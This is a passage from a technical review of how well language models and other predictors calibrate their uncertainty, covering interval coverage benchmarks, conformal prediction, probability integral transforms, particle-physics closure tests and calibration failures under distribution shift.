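Qin and Andriushchenko tested three models' intervals at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels, with background information in the prompt but no search tool. Unlike FermiEval's models, these gave noticeably wider intervals at higher levels, but the gap between nominal and empirical coverage still grew with the level. If errors were Gaussian and the intervals were too narrow by a constant factor of 1.5, the gap would instead shrink from 19 points at 80% to 14 points at 95%, and other constant factors would also make it shrink over this range.

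In the search test, coverage was about 7 points higher for each model when the prompt specified a 90% level than when it asked for an interval without a level. Without a level, coverage was 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6%, while GPT-5.1's coverage was 77.1% at low effort and 76.0% at high.

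### Newer models and other kinds of question

Results from other tasks are worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested 95% intervals from 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44% across all models and settings, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning effort made no significant difference to coverage in the pooled results. Some models declined many questions, so their figures cover only the questions they answered.

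More recent models show the same problem in data analysis. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3, a short story and an artificial dataset. Each model wrote and ran code to estimate a causal effect, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion, with a 95% interval. The researchers knew the true effect because they had generated the data. In the harder versions, they replaced important variables with noisy measurements.

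Coverage was 39% over 2,231 intervals. It was 79% when the variables were measured directly and 29% with the noisiest measurements. The intervals came from at most 73 tasks, each attempted up to three times by each model, so they are far from independent. Even if each task counted as only one case, the standard error at a true coverage of 95% would be 2.6 points, and 39% would be more than 20 standard errors below 95%. The 79% is less certain because it comes from only about 70 intervals.

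In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. The median interval in this group needed to be 2.7 times as wide. GPT-6 Astra's coverage was 46%. GLM 5.3 had the highest coverage, while GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 had the lowest and needed intervals 6 to 8 times as wide.

The models usually calculated these intervals by resampling the data or using a textbook formula. These methods measure the sampling error in the final calculation but can easily leave out errors from earlier steps, such as reconstructing a variable from noisy measurements. This may explain why coverage fell as the noise increased.

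These studies used different questions and confidence levels, so their figures don't show whether models are improving over time. Within QuantSightBench, newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company.

### Split conformal prediction

If a model's intervals are too narrow, a tester can measure how much wider they need to be. Split conformal prediction does this with a calibration set of questions whose answers are known. FermiEval's version has four steps:

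1. Get the model's interval for each of n calibration questions.
2. Score each one as the larger of L − y and y − U, where y is the truth. The score is positive if the truth is outside the interval and negative if it is strictly inside.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new question, lower L by q and raise U by q.

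Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and the target is 90%. Then k = 0.9 × 20 = 18. If 12 intervals contain the truth and the other seven miss by 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6 orders of magnitude, the 18th smallest score is 3. Widening a new interval of 10⁴ to 10⁶ by 3 orders of magnitude at each end gives 10¹ to 10⁹.

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new question with any calibration question leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. It has at least an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being no higher than the 18th calibration score, in which case the widened interval contains the truth. The argument doesn't require the model's intervals to be good or the errors to be Gaussian.

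With this correction, the FermiEval models had close to nominal coverage. The method guarantees that result for questions of the same kind, so it is not evidence that the models are well calibrated. The Winkler scores, averaged over the three main models, are more informative:

| Nominal level | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original intervals | 29.3 | 59.5 | 292.7 |
| Corrected intervals | 21.9 | 43.0 | 118.8 |
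| Improvement | 25% | 28% | 59% |

Scores in different columns are not comparable, because the multiplier for misses rises from 20 to 200. The average at 99% is also sensitive to a few large errors. One answer 50 orders of magnitude outside its interval adds 20 points to the average over 500 questions, and errors that large are possible because FermiEval allows answers from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

#### Limits of the guarantee

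The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new questions, so the true coverage with any one calibration set can be above or below the target. With 500 calibration questions and a 99% target, the true coverage of the corrected intervals has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points across calibration sets. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the standard deviation is about 3 points.

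Very small calibration sets can't support high coverage levels. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration questions, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 questions for each model and subject, but with 15, even using the largest score as the threshold guarantees only 15/16 coverage, or about 94%.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of question separately. FermiEval's correction widens every interval by the same number of orders of magnitude, so easy questions may end up with intervals that are much too wide while hard ones still have too little coverage. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) reports uneven coverage in neural networks that imitate physical simulations. After conformal correction, overall coverage of 90% intervals was between 90% and 92% on three datasets, but coverage at some forecast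 times differed from 90% by up to 6 points. The guarantee can also fail altogether if the questions, prompt or model settings change after calibration.

Hobor and colleagues made the correction proportional to each interval's width. They divided each error by the width of the original interval and found that the required multiplier q was typically 2 to 5. The new interval extends q original widths on each side of the estimate, so it is 2q times as wide as the original, or typically 4 to 10 times, rather than the 2 to 5 times they describe.

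A proportional correction helps most when the model gives wider intervals for questions it is more likely to get wrong. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy in six models asked for probability distributions over real-world quantities. If the widths carry little information about which questions the model is likely to get wrong, multiplying them can restore average coverage but can't identify those questions.

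#### Prediction sets

For multiple-choice questions, conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of an interval. One common version scores each calibration question as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. With 99 questions and a 90% target, the tester takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 15%. When a model gives A 70%, B 20%, C 7% and D 3%, the set contains A and B.

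The number of answers in a prediction set matters in the same way as the width of an interval, because a set with all four options always contains the right one. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) used conformal sets on five tasks. Every model's average coverage was above the 90% target, and the lowest coverage on any one task was 89.56%. The conformal method itself keeps coverage close to the target, so only the size of the sets distinguishes the models in this test. Some models had larger sets than less accurate models did, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to the remaining uncertainty.

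Coverage can still fall short of the target in practice. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied several conformal methods to scores from language-model graders. Coverage was usually close to the 90% target for summaries, but most methods missed it on reasoning tasks. The paper links low coverage partly to random variation in the cutoff estimated from the calibration data.

### The probability integral transform

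When a model gives a full probability distribution, one calculation can check every level of coverage together. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the share of the predicted distribution that lies at or below the observed value:

u = F(y)

where F is the predicted cumulative distribution and y is the truth. If the age model predicts 41 with a Gaussian error bar of 4 and the person is 35, the truth is 1.5 error bars below the prediction and u = 0.067. If the predicted distributions are right, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The central 90% interval contains the truth when u is between 0.05 and 0.95, and the central 50% interval when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, so a histogram of u contains the coverage at every level.

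With 200 cases and ten equal bins, each bin should contain about 20 cases, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The age model's errors on shifted data are 1.9 times as large as stated, so the two end bins would have about 50 cases each and the two middle bins about 11 each. Distributions that are too narrow typically produce this U shape, while those that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. A slope indicates bias, with too many values near 0 when predictions are too high. If the pulls are all −1 or +1, every case falls in the second or ninth bin.

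The number of histogram bins should suit the number of test cases. *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (2026) uses 1,000 bins of equal probability, most of which would be empty with only 200 cases. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) summarizes the histogram by its entropy, which is close to 1 for a flat histogram and lower for an uneven one. Like ECE, entropy measures the size of the miscalibration but not its direction.

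Language models rarely give a full distribution, but a few requested values are enough for a rough check. QuantSightBench's main prompt asks for a median and the two ends of a 90% interval. These divide the possible outcomes into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If 209 of 1,000 true values fell outside their intervals, with about 105 below and 104 above, that would suggest the intervals are too narrow. If 40 fell below and 169 above, that would suggest the forecasts are also too low.

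Because FermiEval's answers are whole numbers, u needs an adjustment. If a model gives 60% probability to an exponent of 6 and 20% to lower exponents, u jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at 6, and a histogram of u would be uneven even for a perfect forecaster. The usual solution is to draw u at random between 0.2 and 0.8 whenever the true exponent is 6.

For forecasts made one after another, the order of the values is a further check. *exdqlm* (2026), a paper on software for forecasting time series, cites a 1952 result by Rosenblatt that the values are independent as well as uniform when the forecast distributions are the true ones. If high values tend to follow high values, the forecaster is not learning from recent errors, even if the histogram is flat.

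A histogram can also be flat because errors cancel. The forecaster from Gneiting and colleagues that would pass a marginal coverage test also produces an almost perfectly flat histogram, so the tester needs to draw separate histograms for different kinds of input.

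## Closure tests: running the check where the truth is known

When pulls are too wide or coverage is too low, either the model's confidence or the analysis may be wrong. A mistake in the standard deviation, related questions or an unreliable grader can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. A closure test can reveal these faults in the analysis by running it on artificial data for which the tester knows the truth.

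### Three levels of artificial data

The NNPDF collaboration fits neural networks to thousands of collider measurements to find the proton's parton distributions. The researchers make "replicas" of the measurements by adding different random noise to each copy, matching the uncertainties that the experiments report. They fit a network to each replica, and the spread of the networks' predictions is the error bar.

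The collaboration has long tested this method on artificial data, as in *Closure testing the NNPDF3.0 methodology* (2014). The researchers choose a set of distributions as the truth and calculate what each experiment would have measured. They usually choose a single network from an earlier fit, because its shape is more irregular than the average of many networks. Del Debbio, Giani and Wilson (2022), in *Bayesian approach to inverse problems*, use three levels of artificial data:

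- **Level 0 has no noise.** If the true value of a measurement is 10, every network is fitted to 10. A flexible network should match such data almost perfectly. Networks with different random starting points can still disagree between the data points, so their spread shows how much uncertainty comes from gaps in the data.
- **Level 1 adds noise to the data.** The measurement might become 10.8, as in a real experiment, and every network is fitted to 10.8.
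- **Level 2 adds replicas.** Each network gets its own noisy copy of the 10.8, such as 11.5 or 9.9. This is the full procedure, so the spread of the networks should now match their actual errors.

Comparing the levels shows where an error bar comes from. At level 0, where a perfect fit would give 0, Del Debbio and colleagues found an average squared misfit per data point of 0.002 with the newer NNPDF4.0 method and 0.012 with NNPDF3.1. With the older method, the level 0 spread was the largest part of the uncertainty in the gluon distribution, even where data were plentiful. The newer method reduced this spread considerably, which is an improvement only if the smaller error bars still cover the truth.

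### Bias and variance over many datasets

A single artificial dataset can't settle that, because one good result could be luck. In *The Path to Proton Structure at One-Percent Accuracy* (2021), the collaboration generated 25 datasets from the same truth, each with different noise, and fitted 40 replicas to each. It then compared two quantities for measurements that the fits had not used. The bias is the average squared distance between the central prediction and the truth, and the variance is the average squared distance between the replicas and the central prediction. Both are in units of the experimental uncertainty. The test statistic is

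R = √(average bias / average variance)

"Bias" here includes random errors as well as any consistent error in one direction. Suppose the truth is 10, three fits predict 10.5, 9.2 and 10.7, and the replicas in each fit have a standard deviation of 0.7. The average squared error is 0.46, so R = √0.46 / 0.7 = 0.97. Like a pull width, R is 1 if the error bars have the right average size and above 1 if they are too small.

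For Gaussian errors, R contains the same information as the coverage of 68% intervals, as *Parton distribution functions* (2020) explains. The expected coverage is the share of a Gaussian within 1/R standard deviations of its mean. The collaboration found:

| Type of measurement | R | Coverage expected from R | Coverage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lepton pairs and W and Z bosons | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 69% | 69% |
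| Top-quark pairs | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 82% | 75% |
| Single jets | 1.14 ± 0.05 | 62% | 63% |
| Pairs of jets | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 69% | 70% |
| Direct photons | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 84% | 81% |
| Single top quarks | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 75% | 69% |
| All | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 67% | 68% |

The overall result is a clear pass, but the collaboration's conclusion that the uncertainties are also faithful for the separate groups seems too generous. The error bars were about 12% too small for single jets and 40% too large for direct photons, and both values of R are more than two standard errors from 1. These opposite errors partly cancel in the total, as in the earlier tests.

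Del Debbio and colleagues prove that R is exactly 1 in a simplified case where predictions depend linearly on the model's parameters, the noise is Gaussian and the model is flexible enough to represent the truth. If the model is too rigid, the bias rises while the variance stays the same, so R exceeds 1. A poor fitting method can also push R above 1, so R can reveal a problem without identifying its cause.

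### Closure tests with inconsistent data

A successful closure test shows that a procedure works under the assumptions used to generate the data, but not that those assumptions hold. The NNPDF tests assumed that the experiments had reported their uncertainties correctly and that the physical theory was exact, and neither assumption is quite true of real data.

Barontini and colleagues tested what happens when the first assumption fails. They generated data with the full experimental errors but told the fit that some of the shared errors were smaller than they really were. (A shared error, such as a miscalibrated detector, moves many measurements together.) They ran 25 fits of 100 replicas for each setting and measured the typical error in units of the fit's own error bar, which should again be 1. The middle column below covers fits that were told 40% of the true size of the shared errors,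 or 33% for jets:

| Measurements with understated errors | Correct errors | 33–40% of true size | Shared errors left out | Coverage, correct → left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 860 of 2,576, in a fit to one class of data | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 72% → 52% |
| 48 of 3,772 (lepton pairs) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 74% → 63% |
| 171 of 3,793 (jets) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 75% → 45% |

The fits remained surprisingly reliable until the shared errors were almost entirely missing. The number of bad measurements mattered less than what they measured. The jet data were under 5% of the total but largely determined part of the gluon distribution, so few other measurements could correct them. Some predictions for top-quark production, which also depends on the gluon distribution, then had errors more than five times as large as stated.

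The cause of the failure also varied. When many measurements had understated errors, the main effect was to shrink the fit's error bars. When only one dataset was affected, the error bars stayed about the same, but the predictions moved away from the truth.

In a real fit the truth is unknown, so Barontini and colleagues used the closure test to develop a check for such problems that doesn't need it. They refit the data with one dataset given as much weight as all the others combined. If that dataset still fits badly, or another now fits much worse, they flag the upweighted dataset as inconsistent. With a suitable threshold, the check classified an inconsistent dataset and a consistent one correctly about 90% of the time each. These rates come from one dataset of each kind in the most extreme scenario, so they may not apply to milder problems.

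Closure tests are also poorly suited to regions without data. For these, the NNPDF collaboration uses "future tests", which fit only older measurements and predict newer ones. When the fit excluded data from HERA (a collider in Hamburg) and later colliders, the average squared error on the excluded measurements was 19.5 times the value expected from the experimental uncertainties alone. Including the fit's own uncertainty reduced this ratio to 1.16, so the error bars had grown by about the right amount. But the researchers developed the method when the newer data was already available, so this is a weaker test than a true forecast.

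### Adding a failure to close to the error bar

If a closure test fails, the best response is to find the cause and fix it. If a difference remains, physicists often treat it as an extra source of uncertainty and add it to the error bar in quadrature. Suppose the age model has an error bar of 4 years, and its estimates on artificial photographs are 3 years too high on average. The new error bar is √(4² + 3²) = 5 years. The pulls then have a mean of 0.6 and a width of 0.8, so their average square is 1, but the estimates are still 3 years too high on average.

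This works for one person's age but can fail for an average. Over 100 people, the random part of the error falls from 4 years to 0.4, while the 3-year bias stays the same. The right error bar for their average age is √(0.4² + 3²) ≈ 3.0 years. Treating the new 5-year error bars as independent would give only 0.5 years.

Groups that fit parton distributions deal with imperfect data and theory in several ways. Del Debbio and colleagues add the estimated theoretical uncertainty to the experimental uncertainty before fitting, so that it affects both the noise in the replicas and the weight of each measurement. According to *Parton distribution functions and theory parameters* (2026), the CT and MSHT groups use explicit tolerance factors, while NNPDF tries to select a consistent dataset beforehand. A tolerance factor widens the range of fits that count as compatible with the data. For example,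 accepting an increase of 9 in chi-squared instead of the usual 1 makes the error bars three times as wide.

### Artificial grades from the model's own probabilities

The simplest closure test for a language model keeps its stated probabilities and replaces the real grades with random ones. An answer with 90% confidence counts as right with probability 0.9. This makes the stated confidence accurate by construction, so over many repeats the pulls should have a mean of 0 and a width of 1. With 1,000 repeats, the standard errors are about 0.03 for the mean and 0.02 for the width.

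For an image classifier, the tester draws the true class from the full list of probabilities, such as 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% fox. For a numerical prediction, the tester draws the true value from the predicted distribution and checks that 90% intervals contain it 90% of the time.

The following mistakes would all show up in such a test. The second row uses the model that gives 90% confidence to 500 answers and 50% to another 500, and the others use 400 answers at 90%:

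| Analysis | Mean pull | Pull width |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1.0 |
| Uses the average confidence for every answer | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ignores that answers are right or wrong in groups of four | 0 | 2.0 |
| Ignores errors by the grader | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Corrects for the grader but keeps the old standard deviation | 0 | 1.5 |

The tester can find the last three only by building the problem into the artificial data, either by drawing grades in groups or by changing some of them at the grader's known error rates. The table uses the grader described earlier, which accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. Correcting for that grader's errors restores the right average accuracy but also magnifies the random variation, so the standard deviation has to increase.

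This test can't show whether the model is calibrated. It never uses the real grades, so a model that assigned 90% confidence to random guesses would pass.

#### The ECE that noise alone produces

The same simulation shows how large the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is likely to be. Suppose 400 answers have confidences close to 90%, and the tester sorts them into ten bins of 40. The accuracy in each bin has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40) = 0.047. The average size of a Gaussian error is about 0.8 standard errors, so the expected ECE is about 0.04, although every confidence is correct. In general, for N answers in M equal bins,

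expected ECE ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) × M / N)

| Answers near 90% | One bin | Ten equal bins |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.012 | 0.038 |
| 4,000 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 40,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

With 400 answers and ten bins, about 95% of calibrated batches would have an ECE between 0.02 and 0.06. If the model were overconfident by 2 points, the average ECE would rise only from 0.038 to about 0.044, far too little to notice in one batch. A reported ECE of 0.04 could therefore come from a calibrated model or one that is overconfident by 2 points, so it is useful to publish the simulated range beside it.

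### Injecting a known miscalibration

A test that raises no false alarms may also miss real errors. To find out, the tester draws the artificial grades from probabilities that differ from the stated ones by a known amount. For 400 answers with a stated confidence of 90%, the results are:

| True accuracy | Average pull | Runs with a pull of at least 2 in size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 5.5% |
| 88% | 1.3 | 29% |
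| 85% | 3.3 | 88% |
| 80% | 6.7 | More than 99.9% |

The held-out batch had a pull of 1.3. If the model's true accuracy is 88%, a test of this size would miss the miscalibration about 70% of the time, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that the model is calibrated.

The tester should also inject errors that cancel, such as a true accuracy of 95% on 300 factual questions and 75% on 100 arithmetic problems. The overall pull then reaches 2 in either direction in only 4.5% of runs, less often than for a calibrated model, because the total number of correct answers varies slightly less. Separate pulls for the two subjects average −2.9 and +5.0. Before any real grades are available, this test shows the tester which groups to examine.

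### Questions with a known probability

The artificial grades above test only the analysis. A tester can also test the model itself by asking questions whose correct probability is known. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, created LifeEval for this purpose. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death and states its confidence that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

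We can calculate the correct confidence for a guess about age at death from US life tables. If the model guesses that a man who has reached 25 will die at 78, with a margin of 5 years, the correct confidence is the share of such men who die between the ages of 73 and 83. Changing the margin makes the question harder or easier while keeping the subject the same. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is right.

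They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 808 combinations of sex, age and margin, and kept the 751 questions that every model had answered properly for the main comparison. Averaged over the models:

- **With a margin of 1 year**, confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%.
- **With a margin of 20 years**, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

The models were therefore very overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. It probably occurs because confidence changes too little with difficulty. Between the two margins, the true probability rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46.

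| Model | True probability | Confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
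| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The slope measures how quickly overconfidence grows with difficulty, and is 0 if overconfidence does not change. A model that always made the best guess but gave every question the same confidence would have a slope of 1, so Claude Haiku 3 seems to have almost ignored the margin. GPT-4o's average confidence was only about 5 points too high, but its slope of 0.60 shows that it was overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and that these larger errors partly cancelled in the average.

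The top five models in the table are the ones the researchers classed as reasoning models. Their correlations between confidence and true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six.

Known probabilities also remove the noise from the ECE. If Michael and colleagues had checked each answer against one person's actual lifespan, chance alone would have produced an ECE of roughly 0.04 with 751 questions and ten bins. Most of the reasoning models' ECE values were no larger than that, so the test could not have distinguished those values from perfect calibration.

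#### Memorised tables and other subjects

The life tables are public, and some models may have memorised them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. It found strong evidence in 22% of all responses, and in over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the low errors of these two models may partly reflect memorisation. But Claude Sonnet 4 found strong evidence in only one response from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had an ECE of 0.040. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only responses with no sign of memorisation.

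The study also included five ordinary question sets. Across all the sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Most models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam. But difficulty depends on the model. On the 86 logic problems in the final comparison, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 81% confidence and 42% accuracy, while GPT-o3 had 82% confidence and 97% accuracy.

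These results are harder to interpret than LifeEval's. If a tester sorts questions by how often models got them right, bad luck will put some questions in the hard group, which exaggerates overconfidence there. LifeEval avoids this because the life tables determine the difficulty in advance. But its questions are all alike, so the size of the effect may differ in other subjects.

### Known shifts in simulated data

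A closure test can include a distribution shift if the tester generates the shifted data. The FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, did this with simulated particle collisions. Entrants had to estimate the ratio of the number of Higgs bosons in a dataset to the number predicted by the standard theory of particle physics, and give a 68.27% interval for that ratio. The main background process is about a thousand times more common than the Higgs signal (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025, *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge*).

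The organisers supplied 280 million simulated collisions and a program that could distort them in six ways. Three of the distortions changed measured quantities, such as the energy of particle jets, and three changed the amounts of background. The test data contained all six, at strengths the entrants didn't know. A classifier built without accounting for these distortions would misestimate the amount of background and give a biased answer.

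#### A score based on coverage

Benato, Bhimji and colleagues (2024), in *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition*, define the score as

score = −ln[(w + 0.01) × f(c)]

where w is the average width of the intervals and c is their coverage. Higher scores are better. The penalty f is 1 if coverage is within two standard errors of 68.27%. Beyond that, it grows with the fourth power of the remaining distance when coverage is too low and with the third power when it is too high. With 1,000 simulated experiments, the standard error is 1.5 points, so coverage between about 65.3% and 71.2% has no penalty. At five standard errors from the target, f is 1 + 3⁴ = 82 for low coverage and 1 + 3³ = 28 for high coverage. The difference reflects physicists' preference for error bars that are too large over ones that are too small, as *Contrastive Normalizing Flows for Uncertainty-Aware Parameter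 Estimation* (2025), which describes one of the winning methods, also explains.

The final evaluation used 1,000 trials of 100 simulated experiments each, up from 10 trials on the public leaderboard:

| Entry | Public score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| HEPHY (Institute of High Energy Physics, Vienna) | 0.878 | −0.582 |
| Ibrahim Elsharkawy (University of Illinois) | 0.823 | −0.576 |
| Yota Hashizume (Kyoto University) | 0.179 | −2.16 |

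The organisers resampled the results, found that they couldn't reliably separate the top two, and declared a tie. All three entries estimated both the number of Higgs bosons and the strengths of the distortions from the test data. HEPHY, for example, trained networks to predict how each distortion changes the data and then fitted all the unknown strengths together.

*Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (2025) reports average coverage of 66.8% and 67.0% for the top two entries, with average widths of 0.46 and 0.50. Coverage was less than 1.5 points below target despite six unknown shifts. Without a coverage penalty, intervals of those widths would score about 0.7, which suggests that the negative final scores came mostly from that penalty. Like a pull, the penalty depends on standard errors, so it becomes stricter as the test gets larger.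 A shortfall of 1.4 points is about one standard error with 1,000 experiments and nearly ten with 100,000.

A tester could use the same design for a vision model that estimates people's ages from photographs. The tester would apply blur, noise and brightness changes at random strengths, hide those strengths from the model, and check whether its intervals still contain the true ages as often as stated.

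Benato and colleagues say the main limitation is the restriction to "known unknowns". The entrants knew every kind of distortion and could generate as many examples as they liked, so the results don't show how their methods would handle an unexpected one. Some entrants also cut off their intervals at 3 because they knew the true value in the artificial data never exceeded it. This made the intervals narrower without reducing coverage, but no physicist analysing real data would know such a limit.

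## What happens to stated confidence when the data shift

Entrants in the Higgs challenge knew every way the data might change. Users of a language model or an image classifier rarely do, and the model's stated confidence may not change when the data do. A new mix of questions can expose errors that used to cancel, as when arithmetic problems replaced most of the factual questions in the 400-answer example. But calibration can also fail after a shift even if the model had no hidden errors on its original data.

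### A change in how common each answer is

The label-shift example was a classifier whose 90% for one scan pattern was correct at a clinic where half the patients had a disease, but should have been 50% where only a tenth did. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of disease after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio

At both clinics, the pattern is 9 times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. The odds of disease before the scan are 1 at the first clinic and 1/9 at the second, so the odds after it are 9 and 1. The probability of disease therefore falls from 90% at the first clinic to 50% at the second, but the classifier still gives 90%.

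The same calculation works for any other output:

| Stated probability of disease | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability at the second clinic | 1.2% | 10% | 50% | 92% |

Gambhir, Nachman and Thaler (2022) make the same point in *Bias and Priors in Machine Learning Calibrations for High Energy Physics* about classifiers that separate signal from background. If the share of signal differs between the training and test data, the output is no longer the probability of signal. They add that this rarely matters in particle physics, because physicists almost never use a classifier's score as a probability. It could matter more in medicine, where doctors and patients might well use the score that way.

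The overall pull can miss this failure entirely. Suppose the pattern appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The classifier then answers "disease" with 90% confidence when it finds the pattern and "healthy" with 90% confidence when it doesn't. With 1,000 patients at the second clinic, the results are:

| Answer | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 180 | 90 | 50% | +17.9 |
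| Healthy | 820 | 810 | 99% | −8.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

Overall accuracy equals the stated 90%, but half the patients told they have the disease are healthy. Separate pulls for each answer are therefore essential whenever the answers may have become more or less common.

### Estimates that depend on the training population

Numerical predictions have the same weakness. Suppose the true values z in the training data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a sensor gives a reading x = z + n, where the noise n also has a standard deviation of 1. The readings have a variance of 2, and only half of it comes from real differences in z. The best estimate therefore goes only halfway from the average to the reading:

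estimate = x / 2

error = x / 2 − z = (n − z) / 2

The error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2 / 2 ≈ 0.71. With enough data, a network that learns its own error bars would learn both the estimate and this standard deviation, so its pulls on held-out data would have a mean of 0 and a width of 1.

If someone uses the network on cases whose true values are centred at 3, still with a standard deviation of 1, the error is still (n − z) / 2, but its mean is now −1.5. Its standard deviation is still 0.71, so the pulls have a mean of −1.5 / 0.71 ≈ −2.1 and a width of 1. A 68% interval contains the truth when the pull is between −1 and +1, so the 68% intervals now contain the truth only 13% of the time, and the 90% intervals 32% of the time.

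The network's estimates for the new cases are 1.5 too low, but its error bar is the right size. The best estimate for these cases is x / 2 + 1.5, with the same error of 0.71. A tester who checked only the width of the error bar would therefore find nothing wrong.

Gambhir and colleagues call this prior dependence. If the training values have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the noise has standard deviation ε, they show that the learned estimate is

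estimate = (ε²μ + σ²x) / (ε² + σ²)

and that the average error for cases with true value z is

bias = ε² / (σ² + ε²) × (μ − z)

With μ = 0 and σ = ε = 1, the bias at z = 3 is −1.5, as before. The formula also applies to held-out data. The few cases there with a true value near 3 get estimates that are about 1.5 too low on average, but cases near −3 get estimates that are about 1.5 too high, and the overall pulls look perfect.

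The bias shrinks when the training values are more spread out. The following table uses the same shifted cases, centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 1:

| Spread of training values | Estimate | Error bar | Mean pull | Pull width | Coverage of 68% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5x | 0.71 | −2.1 | 1.00 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.8x | 0.89 | −0.7 | 0.92 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.9x | 0.95 | −0.3 | 0.95 | 68% |

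With a spread of 3, the shifted cases are only one standard deviation from the training average, and the network relies mostly on the reading.

Gambhir and colleagues found the same problem in simulated data from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The detector measured the combined mass of two particle jets about 5% too low, so they trained a network to correct it. (Particle physicists call this correction a calibration, a different use of the word.) The training data were ordinary collisions, in which high masses are much rarer than low ones. The corrected mass was right on average for other ordinary collisions, but far from correct on average for pairs of jets with a combined mass close to 2.8 TeV, such as a heavy new particle might produce.

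A second network, which learned how the detector responds to each true mass, was accurate on both samples. In the Gaussian example, this approach gives x as the estimate, with an error bar of 1. Its pulls have a mean of 0 and a width of 1 in both populations, but its error bars are 41% wider than they need to be for the training population. The approach also works only if the sensor's noise stays the same and the training data include the range of values that occur later.

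### Predictions outside the training range

Outside the range of the training data, a model's predictions and error bars depend on its assumptions. Suppose the true relation is y = x², the training data cover values of x from 0 to 1 with noise of 0.1, and the model fits a straight line. The best fit is y = x − 1/6. Inside the range, its errors have a standard deviation of about 0.125, including the noise. With that error bar, the pulls have a mean of 0 and a width of 1. At x = 2, the line predicts 1.83 but the true value is 4, so the same error bar gives a pull of −17.

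More flexible models fit better inside the range but still have to guess outside it. In their curve-fitting experiment, Haußmann and colleagues compared four methods:

- a Gaussian process, which assumes in advance how smoothly the curve varies
- a neural network with conformal intervals
- a Bayesian neural network
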